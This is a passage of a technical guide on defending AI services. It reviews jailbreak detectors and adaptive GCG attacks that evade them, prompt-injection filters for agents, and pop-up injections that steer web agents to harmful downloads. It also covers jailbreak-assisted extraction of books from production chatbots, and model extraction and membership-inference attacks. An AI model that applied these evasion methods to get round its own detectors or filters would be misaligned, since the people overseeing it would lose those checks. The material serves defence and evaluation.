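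A service's average false-alarm rate can be low even when it wrongly refuses many requests in one field. If biology makes up 1% of traffic and all the false alarms fall there, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% means the service wrongly refuses one biology request in twenty. Operators should measure false alarms separately for people whose work resembles the forbidden subject.

### Adapted attacks and harmless prompts that sound harmful

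Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than an external filter, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Tests from June 2026 show that this depends on what the attacker can see. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They had full access to the model and the detector, and extended GCG to minimise

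$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances fooling the model (the first term) against lowering the detector's score (the second), as in the attacks on image detectors. HiddenDetect compares the model's activations with a direction associated with refusals, so for this detector the second term measures how closely the two align. HSF is a small classifier on the model's last layer, SaP defines a region of safe activations, and GradSafe uses the model's gradients.

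The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. They also tested harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake or a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting tricks to watch for. MTK, in the last row, is their own detector, which they promote in the paper.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks flagged | Adapted attacks flagged, Llama 2 | Adapted attacks flagged, Vicuna | Harmless prompts that sound harmful flagged |
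|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| GradCuff | 90% | Not tested | Not tested | 12% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | Not tested | Not tested | 4% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | Not tested | Not tested | 55% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 2% |

The adapted attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped the first four detectors an average of 60% of the time on Llama 2 and 88% of the time on Vicuna. Both are small models from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Customers of a closed model can't compute the gradients this attack needs, though the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on a guard classifier succeeded with much less information. The result matters most to anyone who publishes a model's parameters along with a probe meant to protect it.

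False alarms varied more among detectors than the researchers' summary implies. The summary says most detectors flagged a far larger share of harmless prompts that sound harmful than of ordinary ones. This was true of four of the seven existing detectors, but HiddenDetect's rate hardly changed and the rates for SaP and SmoothLLM fell slightly. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the request, caught nearly every attack but had the most false alarms, wrongly flagging more than half of the harmless prompts.

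Adding such prompts, labelled as harmless, to the training data cut SelfDefend's false alarms from 55% to 26% without loss of detection. For SaP, the same change cut false alarms from 3% to 1% but also lowered the share of attacks it caught from 73% to 41%. An operator who retrains a filter to reduce over-refusal therefore has to repeat the attack tests.

At every layer of the model, MTK ranks 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmless, by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It raises an alarm if the sequence of ranks differs from the sequences that harmless prompts produce. A quarter of the stored harmless prompts sound harmful, which probably helps keep the false alarm rate low. MTK did best by a wide margin, but its inventors also designed the attack on it. Ranks don't change smoothly, so that attack had to minimise an approximation.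 An attack with a better objective might still defeat MTK, as happened with the dropout detector, so MTK needs independent testing.

### Filters for agents that read outside material

An agent, a language model that uses tools such as email or a web browser, needs a filter that checks whatever it reads for prompt injections. The filter can't reject everything suspicious, because one email may contain both an attack and an invoice the user wants to pay.

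Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, recommend a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task and the output of each tool. It removes suspicious instructions from the output and keeps the rest before the agent reads it. A second filter, the Minimizer, checks the agent's requests to each tool and deletes private information that the tool doesn't need. The researchers tested both filters with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

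| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool output | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 55% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The ordinary detector stopped most attacks, but it halved the number of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the same detector cut the share of tasks completed from 52% to 7%. CaMeL, which controls the agent's actions with a special interpreter and fixed policies, blocked every attack but left the agent less useful than the Sanitizer did. It was also slower, taking about 8,400 seconds on two groups of tasks compared with about 3,300.

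The Sanitizer's 0% attack success rate did not hold up in the researchers' own stronger test. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, they first tried the standard attacks, then seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless data, and finally a language model that knew about the defence and revised each attack up to ten times. Together these succeeded 30% of the time against the Sanitizer and 76% of the time against PromptArmor, a rival filter that also uses a language model. Rewriting seems better than deleting suspicious passages, but a 30% success rate is still too high to give the system unsupervised access to a bank account.

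The researchers also found that the benchmarks were misleading. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted each use as a successful attack. When the researchers removed this rule, attack success against an undefended agent fell from over 70% to 9%. Some AgentDojo injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not have completed those tasks with any defence.

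Agents that browse the web are even harder to protect. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences on 360 pages based on ten real websites. Each page showed a pop-up that looked like a normal notice, but its button led to an attacker-controlled file download, sign-in page or permission request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm.

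One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. For the adapted attacks, the attacker knew how the defence worked but not its parameters. The attacker had up to ten rounds to revise the wording and appearance, including the first try with the unmodified page. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the best-known detector in the group and against the three defences that made a noticeable difference.

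| Defence | Agent with page elements: fixed | Adapted | Agent with screenshots only: fixed | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | 92% | – |
| WARD-2B, classifies page content | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| SnapGuard, examines screenshots | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction, checks each proposed action against the task | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| ICD, shows the agent examples of careful reasoning | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

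Adapted attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average against each agent. SnapGuard's good result with the fixed pages was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, and the test pages happened to be plain, so an attacker could get past it by changing how the pages looked. DeAction did better on the agent with page elements, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Several defences had stopped almost every attack in an older test, where the attacker's aim was written openly in the pop-ups. A filter that uses only a screenshot can't determine where a button leads, even if it interprets the text correctly.

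Both agents used a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Without further adjustment, the adapted pages also worked on agents built on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An attacker can therefore prepare a page on one agent and use it on another they have never queried.

The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0% for both agents, but the detector now flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups in screenshots and 77% when it also had the page's text, up from about 1% before retraining. The 0% figure also appears to come from a fixed set of pages, not from new attacks against the retrained detector. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups, most of which an agent on the real web has to be able to handle.

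## Keeping personal, secret and memorised text out of outputs

Guard classifiers judge whether an answer is dangerous, but an answer on a harmless subject can still contain text the user should not receive, such as a password, a patient's address or a chapter of a novel from the training data. These have little in common, so each needs its own kind of filter.

### A tool for each kind of text

Credentials and identifiers usually have a fixed format, so a pattern can find them. A pattern for payment cards might look for any 16 digits in a row, which can also match order numbers. The Luhn algorithm calculates the final digit of a card number from the others, so checking that digit discards about 90% of accidental matches and keeps every genuine card number. International bank account numbers have two check digits, which a random string gets right about one time in 97. A password that somebody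 made up has no fixed format, but an operator who knows it can store its hash and compare that with the hash of each word in an answer.

Names and addresses are harder to describe with a pattern, so operators look for them with entity recognition, in which a trained model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, a date and so on. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can label "Jordan" as a person in one sentence and a country in the next. It can't determine whether the user is entitled to the information. It would label the author's name in a summary of a novel and another patient's name in an answer to a patient the same way, though only the second should be withheld. It can also miss descriptions that identify somebody without naming them, such as "the only dentist in the village".

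A memorised passage looks like any other prose, so to detect it the operator has to compare the answer with an index of the training data or of the texts that need protection.

Recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) measure how well any of these filters works. Because precision falls when personal data is rare, a supplier's precision figure means little unless the supplier also states how common personal data was in the test. Operators should measure both on a labelled sample of their own answers, separately for card numbers, addresses and each other type of data.

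### Masking, stopping and logging

Masking replaces the detected text with a placeholder such as "[card number]" and lets the rest of the answer through. It suits identifiers and names, because the answer often remains useful and a false alarm removes only a few words. It works less well for a memorised page of a novel, because masking the page would leave nothing of the answer.

Stopping the answer makes more sense when the filter finds a live access token. A token in the output suggests a fault or an attack, and the rest of the answer may contain more secrets. The operator should also replace the token, since an earlier answer may have revealed it. OWASP adds that operators may have to notify people whose data has been exposed.

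Logging alone lets the data out, so it is mainly useful for testing a new filter before it can affect customers. The log can also become a second leak, because it collects every secret the filter finds. For the tool calls of AI agents, OWASP suggests recording parameters in hashed, summarised or redacted form, and the same approach works for flagged answers. An ordinary hash is too weak for a short identifier such as a phone number, because someone who steals the log can hash every possible number and look for a match. A hash that includes a secret key prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

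All three responses are harder to apply when users see the answer as the model writes it. A filter can't check a card number until the last digit arrives, and by then the user has seen the other 15. The system therefore has to hold back some text, at least as much as the longest pattern the filter looks for. For names, it may have to hold back a whole sentence, because the words after a name can change how the filter labels it.

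### Blocking memorised text with a Bloom filter

The simplest way to block memorised text is to compare each finished answer with the training data and generate a new one if it matches. This fails when the model is very confident in the memorised text, because it keeps producing the same words. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, which checks every token before the model outputs it. If a token would complete a ten-token sequence found in an index of the training data, the system sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

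The check has to be fast, and the training data may fill terabytes. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that stores no text. The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To add a ten-token sequence, the system applies $k$ different hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, the system computes its $k$ positions and reports a match if all those bits are 1.

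A stored sequence always matches, so the filter never misses one. A sequence that is not in the index can also match if other sequences happen to have set all its bits. With $N$ stored sequences and $m$ bits, the probability of a false match is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

The expression in brackets is the share of bits that are 1. With 10 bits per stored sequence and 7 hash functions, that share is about 50%, and the chance that all 7 bits are 1 is 0.8%. A 500-token answer contains 491 overlapping ten-token sequences, so it has about four false matches on average. Roughly 98% of such answers have at least one, so a service that stopped at every match would be useless. MemFree only replaces a token, which may be barely noticeable in prose but could break a line of code.

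Using more memory makes false matches rarer. With 30 bits per sequence and 21 hash functions, about half the bits are still 1, but a false match now requires all 21 checked bits to be 1. The probability falls to about 1 in 1.8 million per check, or one false match in every 3,700 answers of 500 tokens.

Storing short sequences makes the filter block common phrases, while storing long ones lets through memorised passages that contain small differences. Some exact matches are harmless, such as a standard software licence or a famous quotation. Heise's *Autocomplete* reports a 2024 study at ETH Zurich in which up to 15% of the outputs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta matched text already on the internet. A filter that indexed the whole web and matched even short sequences would therefore interfere with many ordinary answers.

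Ippolito and colleagues built their filter for the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Storing every ten-token sequence took 40.5 gigabytes, but leaving out sequences that were not repeated often enough reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes. Models are much more likely to memorise text that occurs many times, so the smaller filter makes sense for novels and popular code. It is riskier for personal data, because it can't block somebody's address if that address occurs only once in the training data.

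### Near-copies pass the filter

MemFree blocks every exact copy of a sequence in its index, but Ippolito and colleagues found that training text still appears in the outputs. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training document, had it write the next 50, and compared its text with the real continuation.

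The filter made the continuations less similar to the originals, especially for text that occurred many times in the training data. However, some were still close copies, with only about one token in ten changed. When the filter blocks the exact words, a model may output a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" for "and", and then continue with the memorised text. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the continuation noticeably more similar to the original, presumably because the replacement token steered the model back to the memorised passage.

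The same weakness affected GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant with an option to block suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. Ippolito and colleagues evaded this filter with ordinary user access, using prompts with small changes of style. Copilot's suggestions also got past the filter when nobody was trying to evade it, because they changed capital letters or spaces or contained small mistakes. When the researchers counted near-copies as well as exact copies in GPT-Neo's unfiltered output, they found up to twice as much memorised text.

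A filter could look for similar text instead of identical text, but it would then need a similarity threshold. The researchers counted an output as a near-copy if its BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. They warn that this rule misses some copies and flags some text that a person would not consider copied. Searching terabytes of text for similar passages also takes much longer than looking up a few bits.

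### Text recovered from production models

Developers of commercial chatbots train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and also filter the outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report testing four such systems through their ordinary APIs in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak on them.

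To avoid counting coincidences, the researchers counted only long matching passages. They first joined matching blocks of text separated by at most two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost includes the requests to continue but not the jailbreak.

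| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $120 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |

This book was an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, chosen mostly because an open model had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the book. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright in the United States. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

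The safeguards helped in some cases. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by restarting at each chapter and repeating refused requests. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted the early runs until the researchers changed their settings. They used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models.

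Ahmed and colleagues notified all four developers on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic's app no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but developers routinely retire old models, so the report may not have been the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The developers have since released successors to all four models, and these results don't show how much text the successors would reveal.

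### Fine-tuned models and a disputed figure

Customers who fine-tune a commercial model can weaken its trained refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They report that, when given summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single exact runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced an exact run of more than 26 words.

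Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline percentage. Cooper, who also worked on the study of production models, has three main objections. First, the percentage counts any run of five matching words, pooled from 100 answers for each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Second, the summaries contain names, events and phrases from the passage, so the model can produce short matches without having memorised anything. Third, the models were not tested on books published after their training, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorisation.

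The evidence supports much of this criticism. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real books, it still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the longest passage it reproduced exactly was 18 words. They also compared the books with unrelated books and with answers written for those, and found far fewer matches. That comparison measures how many matches occur by chance, but not how much the summaries gave away.

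In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, which tested the models on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, coverage averaged 48.5% of a book. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of that coverage, and runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6%, or roughly 3% of the average book. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which neither chance nor the summaries can plausibly explain. Fine-tuning therefore does bring out long memorised passages, and a great many of them for a few books, but the headline percentage greatly overstates how much of a typical book the models reproduced.

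Cooper estimates that generating the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, and assembling the fragments into a readable book would require a copy of the original.

The most useful result for operators is that Gemini's output filter kept working after fine-tuning, returning empty answers for passages from many well-known books. A filter outside the model doesn't depend on the model refusing, so a developer that sells fine-tuning should apply it to customers' models as well. The filter was far from complete, though, and Gemini still reproduced 42% of *Sapiens* in runs of at least 50 words. The researchers collected 100 answers per excerpt, which gave them many chances to get passages that the filter missed.

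*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise notes that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract word for word. A test that counts only exact copies would miss these near-copies.

These measurements also matter in court. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office says that effective limits on a model's output can support a developer's claim of fair use. An output filter helps less if the law treats the model itself as a copy. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court reached that conclusion about memorised text in a case against OpenAI, which has appealed.

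### What a refusal reveals

A filter that blocks training data can also reveal what the training data contained. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Debenedetti and colleagues, shows that filters against verbatim training text can allow near-perfect membership inference, which means determining whether a given record was in the training data. This is normally difficult because an attacker has to rely on small differences in the model's behaviour. A filter makes it much easier, because if a service blocks a harmless piece of text whenever the model generates it, the text is probably in the filter's index of training data. This works even if the model has not memorised the text, because the filter checks outputs against the index.

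False matches in a Bloom filter do little to hide which sequences are in the index. With 10 bits per sequence, a sequence that is not in the index has a 0.8% chance of matching, so a single match is strong evidence that the sequence is there. A passage of 20 tokens contains 11 overlapping ten-token sequences, and the chance that all of them match by accident is negligible.

The harm from this depends on what is in the index. Revealing that a model was trained on a famous novel would hurt few people, though it might cause legal problems for the developer. With medical letters or private emails, the fact that a document was in the training data may itself be confidential. Leaving text that occurs only once out of the index reduces this leak, because most private documents occur only once, but it also leaves those documents unprotected against copying.

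A detailed refusal also reveals more than a plain one. When Gemini's filter blocked an answer in Liu and colleagues' tests, it returned the title of the book and the start and end positions of the match. An honest developer can use these details to understand what went wrong, but anyone else can also see exactly what the filter recognised. Liu and colleagues conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run the model. This goes a little too far, since an index of hashes could also record titles and positions.

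Filters for secrets can leak in the same way. If a chatbot blocks only the company's real passwords, somebody can test a guess by asking the chatbot to repeat it and seeing whether it is blocked. A filter that blocks every string formatted like an access token avoids this, because it treats real and invented tokens alike. Operators should therefore use patterns rather than lists of real secrets wherever the secrets have a recognisable format. Where they need a list, long random passwords make guessing impractical.

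### Two theoretical limits

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, distinguishes syntactic censorship, which forbids certain strings, from semantic censorship, which forbids certain meanings. It argues that semantic censorship of outputs is impossible for a model that follows instructions well enough. The argument assumes that the model can write its answer in a code that the user chose and can decode, but that the filter doesn't know. Any innocent-looking text could then carry a forbidden meaning, so the filter would have to block everything or let some forbidden answers through.

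The problem can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This applies, for example, if the model may output any computer program and the rule forbids programs that would do a certain thing when run. A filter can avoid this by rejecting every program it can't analyse, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user can combine permitted answers to work out forbidden information. Suppose an assistant may report a department's total payroll but not anyone's salary. If one person joins the department and nothing else changes, the totals before and after are both permitted, and their difference is that person's salary. This requires no code or especially capable model, only that the filter checks each answer separately or that the user can get some of the parts elsewhere. A filter that also checks earlier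 answers could catch simple cases, but it can't account for what the user has learned from other sources.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion about computing power. It shows that filtering both prompts and answers can be computationally infeasible for filters that are separate from the model and see only its inputs and outputs. The result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems take impractically long to solve. For example, an encrypted harmful request looks just like an encrypted harmless one to anyone who can't decrypt it in the available time, so a filter can't tell them apart if only the model can decode them.

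This concern is realistic because operators often give a filter much less computing power than the model it protects, to keep it cheap and fast. But the result describes the worst case. It doesn't show that current models can follow such requests reliably, or how often real attackers would succeed. It also doesn't establish what an activation probe can detect, since a probe reads the model's internal state and may pick up the harmful request after the model has decoded it.

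### What practical filters can still do

Both limits concern filters that try to judge meaning. An operator can still enforce a rule about strings, such as "no answer contains one of our current access tokens in plain text". A filter can apply this rule without exception if it checks everything that leaves the system, which for an agent includes emails, web addresses and tool-call parameters as well as the text on the user's screen. The rule doesn't cover a token that the model has spelled backwards, but it does cover the more ordinary case in which a model copies a token from a document into its answer because it had no instruction not to.

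Memorisation filters are also most reliable when nobody is attacking. A programmer using a coding assistant usually does not want to copy someone else's code, and a filter with an index of public code can block long exact copies before they reach the program. To catch near-copies, the operator can run a slower comparison on stored answers, for instance with the joining rules that Ahmed and colleagues used. The comparison comes too late to withdraw an answer, but it shows which works the live filter fails to catch.

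The operator can defend against someone trying to extract a whole book by adding up matches over time. Recovering most of the Harry Potter book took between 52 and 480 requests for the model to continue the text. A filter that checks each answer separately might let a short quotation through every time. If it kept a running total for each account and each book, it could allow a few quotations and still stop the attacker long before the last chapter. The attacker could switch accounts, but would then need a way to resume in the middle of the book.

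None of this is enough to protect a secret that would do serious harm if disclosed even once, because a determined user can try codes and combinations that the filter doesn't recognise. OWASP lists limiting the sensitive data in a system among the general controls against attacks through a model's inputs. For example, a hospital assistant answering one patient's questions needs only that patient's records. If the system retrieves only those, no prompt can make the assistant reveal another patient's file.

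## Limiting the confidence information a model returns

An answer that passes every output filter can still leak information through its confidence score, such as the 0.84 in the photograph service's "truck, 0.84". OWASP recommends giving users only as much confidence information as their task requires.

Suppose the logits for truck, car and dog are again 4, 2 and 1. The service could return any of the following, listed roughly from most to least revealing.

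| Option | What the customer sees | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Truck 0.8438, car 0.1142, dog 0.0420 | Every difference between the logits |
| The top two | Truck 0.8438, car 0.1142 | The same, because the third follows by subtraction |
| Rounded values | Truck 0.8, car 0.1, dog 0.0 | Rough differences, and the exact inputs at which a rounded value changes |
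| Deliberately altered values | Truck 0.60, car 0.25, dog 0.15 | The label, and any pattern the alteration leaves |
| The label alone | Truck | Which logit is largest |

Returning only the top few values hides much more in a service with 1,000 classes than in this service. Altered values are harder to rank because their effect depends on how they are altered. MemGuard changes the probabilities to mislead attackers who want to know whether a record was in the training data, but it never changes the label. Prediction poisoning chooses probabilities that would misdirect the training of a model that uses them to copy the original.

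### Copying a small model exactly

The easiest model to extract, or copy from its answers, is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its features into a probability. With two features,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

The second equation converts each probability into its log-odds, which are a sum of the unknown parameters. Three queries are enough to find all three parameters.

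| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability | Log-odds | Result | Result if the service rounds to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b = 0$ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 = 1$ | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 = -2$ | −2.2 |

Rounding leaves the attacker with a fair approximation after three queries, and a few more can remove most of the error. The rounded value changes from 0.5 to 0.6 at a true probability of 0.55, where the log-odds are 0.20, and from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.75, where they are 1.10. The attacker keeps $x_2$ at 0, varies $x_1$, and finds these changes at $x_1 = 0.20$ and $x_1 = 1.10$. The log-odds and $x_1$ both rose by 0.90, so $w_1$ is 1. By halving an interval of length 1 with each query, the attacker can locate each change to within a thousandth in ten queries.

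If the service returns only labels, the attacker can use the same halving method to find the boundary between the classes. The model labels (1, 0) positive and (0, 1) negative. It labels their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), negative, so the boundary lies between that point and (1, 0). Further halving narrows this to (0.667, 0.333), and a second search between (1, 0) and (1, 1) finds (1, 0.5). The boundary is the line through these two points, $x_1 = 2x_2$.

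But an attacker can't learn the scale of the weights from the labels. Weights of 10 and −20 would give the same boundary and therefore the same labels, though the probability at (1, 0) would be 0.99995 instead of 0.731. An attacker who wants only the labels doesn't need the scale.

### What extraction costs with and without scores

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on models they had trained in their own accounts at commercial services. Copying a logistic regression with $d$ features takes $d+1$ queries, or $c(d+1)$ with $c$ classes. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for 7 cents. Copying another model took 1,485 queries because they first had to work out how Amazon prepared the inputs. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

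Without scores, copying a two-class linear model by searching for its boundary took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations that scores provide. Another method trains a rough copy, queries the service about the inputs on which the copy is least certain, and retrains. It took 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement with the original model. For logistic regressions with several classes, the same method reached 99.9% agreement with about 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as with scores, and those queries would have cost $2.60 at Amazon's prices at the time.

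Copying small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would cost an attacker less than paying for the service. Withholding scores can therefore protect the income a service earns from a large model, but it offers little protection to a small model that detects fraud or spam, because an attacker with one copy can search in private for inputs that evade detection.

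Rounding the probabilities helped less than withholding them. Probabilities with four or five decimals were as useful to the attacker as unrounded ones. With two or three decimals, the attacker's copies of the model were less accurate, but still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone.

Rounding works better for some decision trees, which sort each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final group, called a leaf. A precise confidence score often identifies the leaf, so an attacker can change one feature at a time and see when the input moves to a different leaf. Rounding to three or four decimals gave many leaves the same score and severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees tested. On two trees, the attack remained effective until the scores were rounded to two decimals. For trees that predict a number, such as a price, rounding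 the confidence had no effect because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

If the labels are still correct, an attacker copying the model can also ignore altered probabilities and use methods that need only labels. Prediction poisoning then hinders the attacker no more than returning labels alone would.

### Adversarial examples and model inversion

Without confidence scores, an attacker has to search for an adversarial example by following the model's decision boundary. How much this slows the search depends on the task. In tests of OARS against the Blacklight defence, the quickest label-only attack on small CIFAR-10 pictures needed no more queries than the quickest score-based one. When the attacker aimed for a specific wrong label on the larger ImageNet pictures, label-only attacks took roughly three to four times as many queries as score-based ones and succeeded half as often.

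Withholding confidence scores has some value for large images and specific targets, but almost none for small images. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on a guard classifier showed that even a yes-or-no signal can be enough for an attacker. OWASP warns that withholding scores can resemble gradient masking, which is a fragile defence if used alone.

Model inversion reconstructs what the training data for a class looked like. For a face-recognition model, the attacker might start with a grey picture and adjust it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a particular person. The result can resemble that person's face. If the model returns only a name, the attacker can't tell at first which adjustments help, because the grey picture and slightly altered versions of it probably all get the same wrong name. The attacker can instead start from any picture that gets the right name and move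 it away from the boundary where the name changes, but measuring the distance to that boundary takes many queries at each step.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that many inversion attacks work better with full access to a model, so an attacker can get around withheld scores by first extracting a copy of the model and then inverting the copy. A service that withholds scores to prevent inversion therefore also has to make extraction difficult.

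### Membership inference from labels alone

Membership inference can harm someone even if it reveals nothing else about their record. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer. The usual attack relies on overfitting, which makes a model more confident about its training examples than about new ones. The attacker queries the model with the person's record and guesses that it was in the training data if the confidence is above a threshold.

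The simplest label-only attack guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct. If half of the tested records are members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where the two terms are the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A model that is right about every training record and 60% of new ones gives this attack an accuracy of 70%. The attack is called the gap attack.

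Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, improved on it by measuring how far a record lies from the model's boundary. In the logistic regression above, (1, 0) is 0.45 from the boundary and (0, 1) is twice as far, at 0.89. The log-odds of (0, 1) are also twice as large in magnitude. An attacker can therefore rank inputs by confidence using their distances, without knowing the scale that relates distance to log-odds. The relationship is only approximate for neural networks, because their boundaries are curved.

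A simpler version adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays correct. The table gives the accuracy of attacks on balanced sets of members and non-members, where random guessing would give 50%. For the first four datasets, the label-only figures come from the noise method with 10,000 queries per record. The figure for the digits comes from boundary distance.

| Training data | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
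|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays (Texas) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Places visited (Location) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

MemGuard made the confidence attack no better than guessing but could not affect the label-only attacks, because it never changes a label. Even the gap attack did better than the confidence attack against MemGuard. The original evaluation had used attacks tuned on undefended models, so they looked for high scores that MemGuard had removed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest checking any such defence by comparing the confidence attack with the gap attack. If the confidence attack does much worse, the defence is only hiding the signal in the scores.

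The label-only attacks need more queries. On CIFAR-10, measuring the boundary distance took about 2,500 queries per picture, which cost about 25 cents at the time, to match the confidence attack, which needs one query. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks were still four percentage points more accurate than the gap attack. An attacker interested in one patient can easily afford 2,500 queries, but checking a million records at that rate would take 2.5 billion.

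These results probably overstate the danger to a well-trained model. The researchers deliberately used small training sets, which cause heavy overfitting, and all the attacks became less accurate as the sets grew. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how sure the attacker can be about any one person. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot label-only attack, reports that earlier label-only attacks struggle to identify many members at a low false positive rate.

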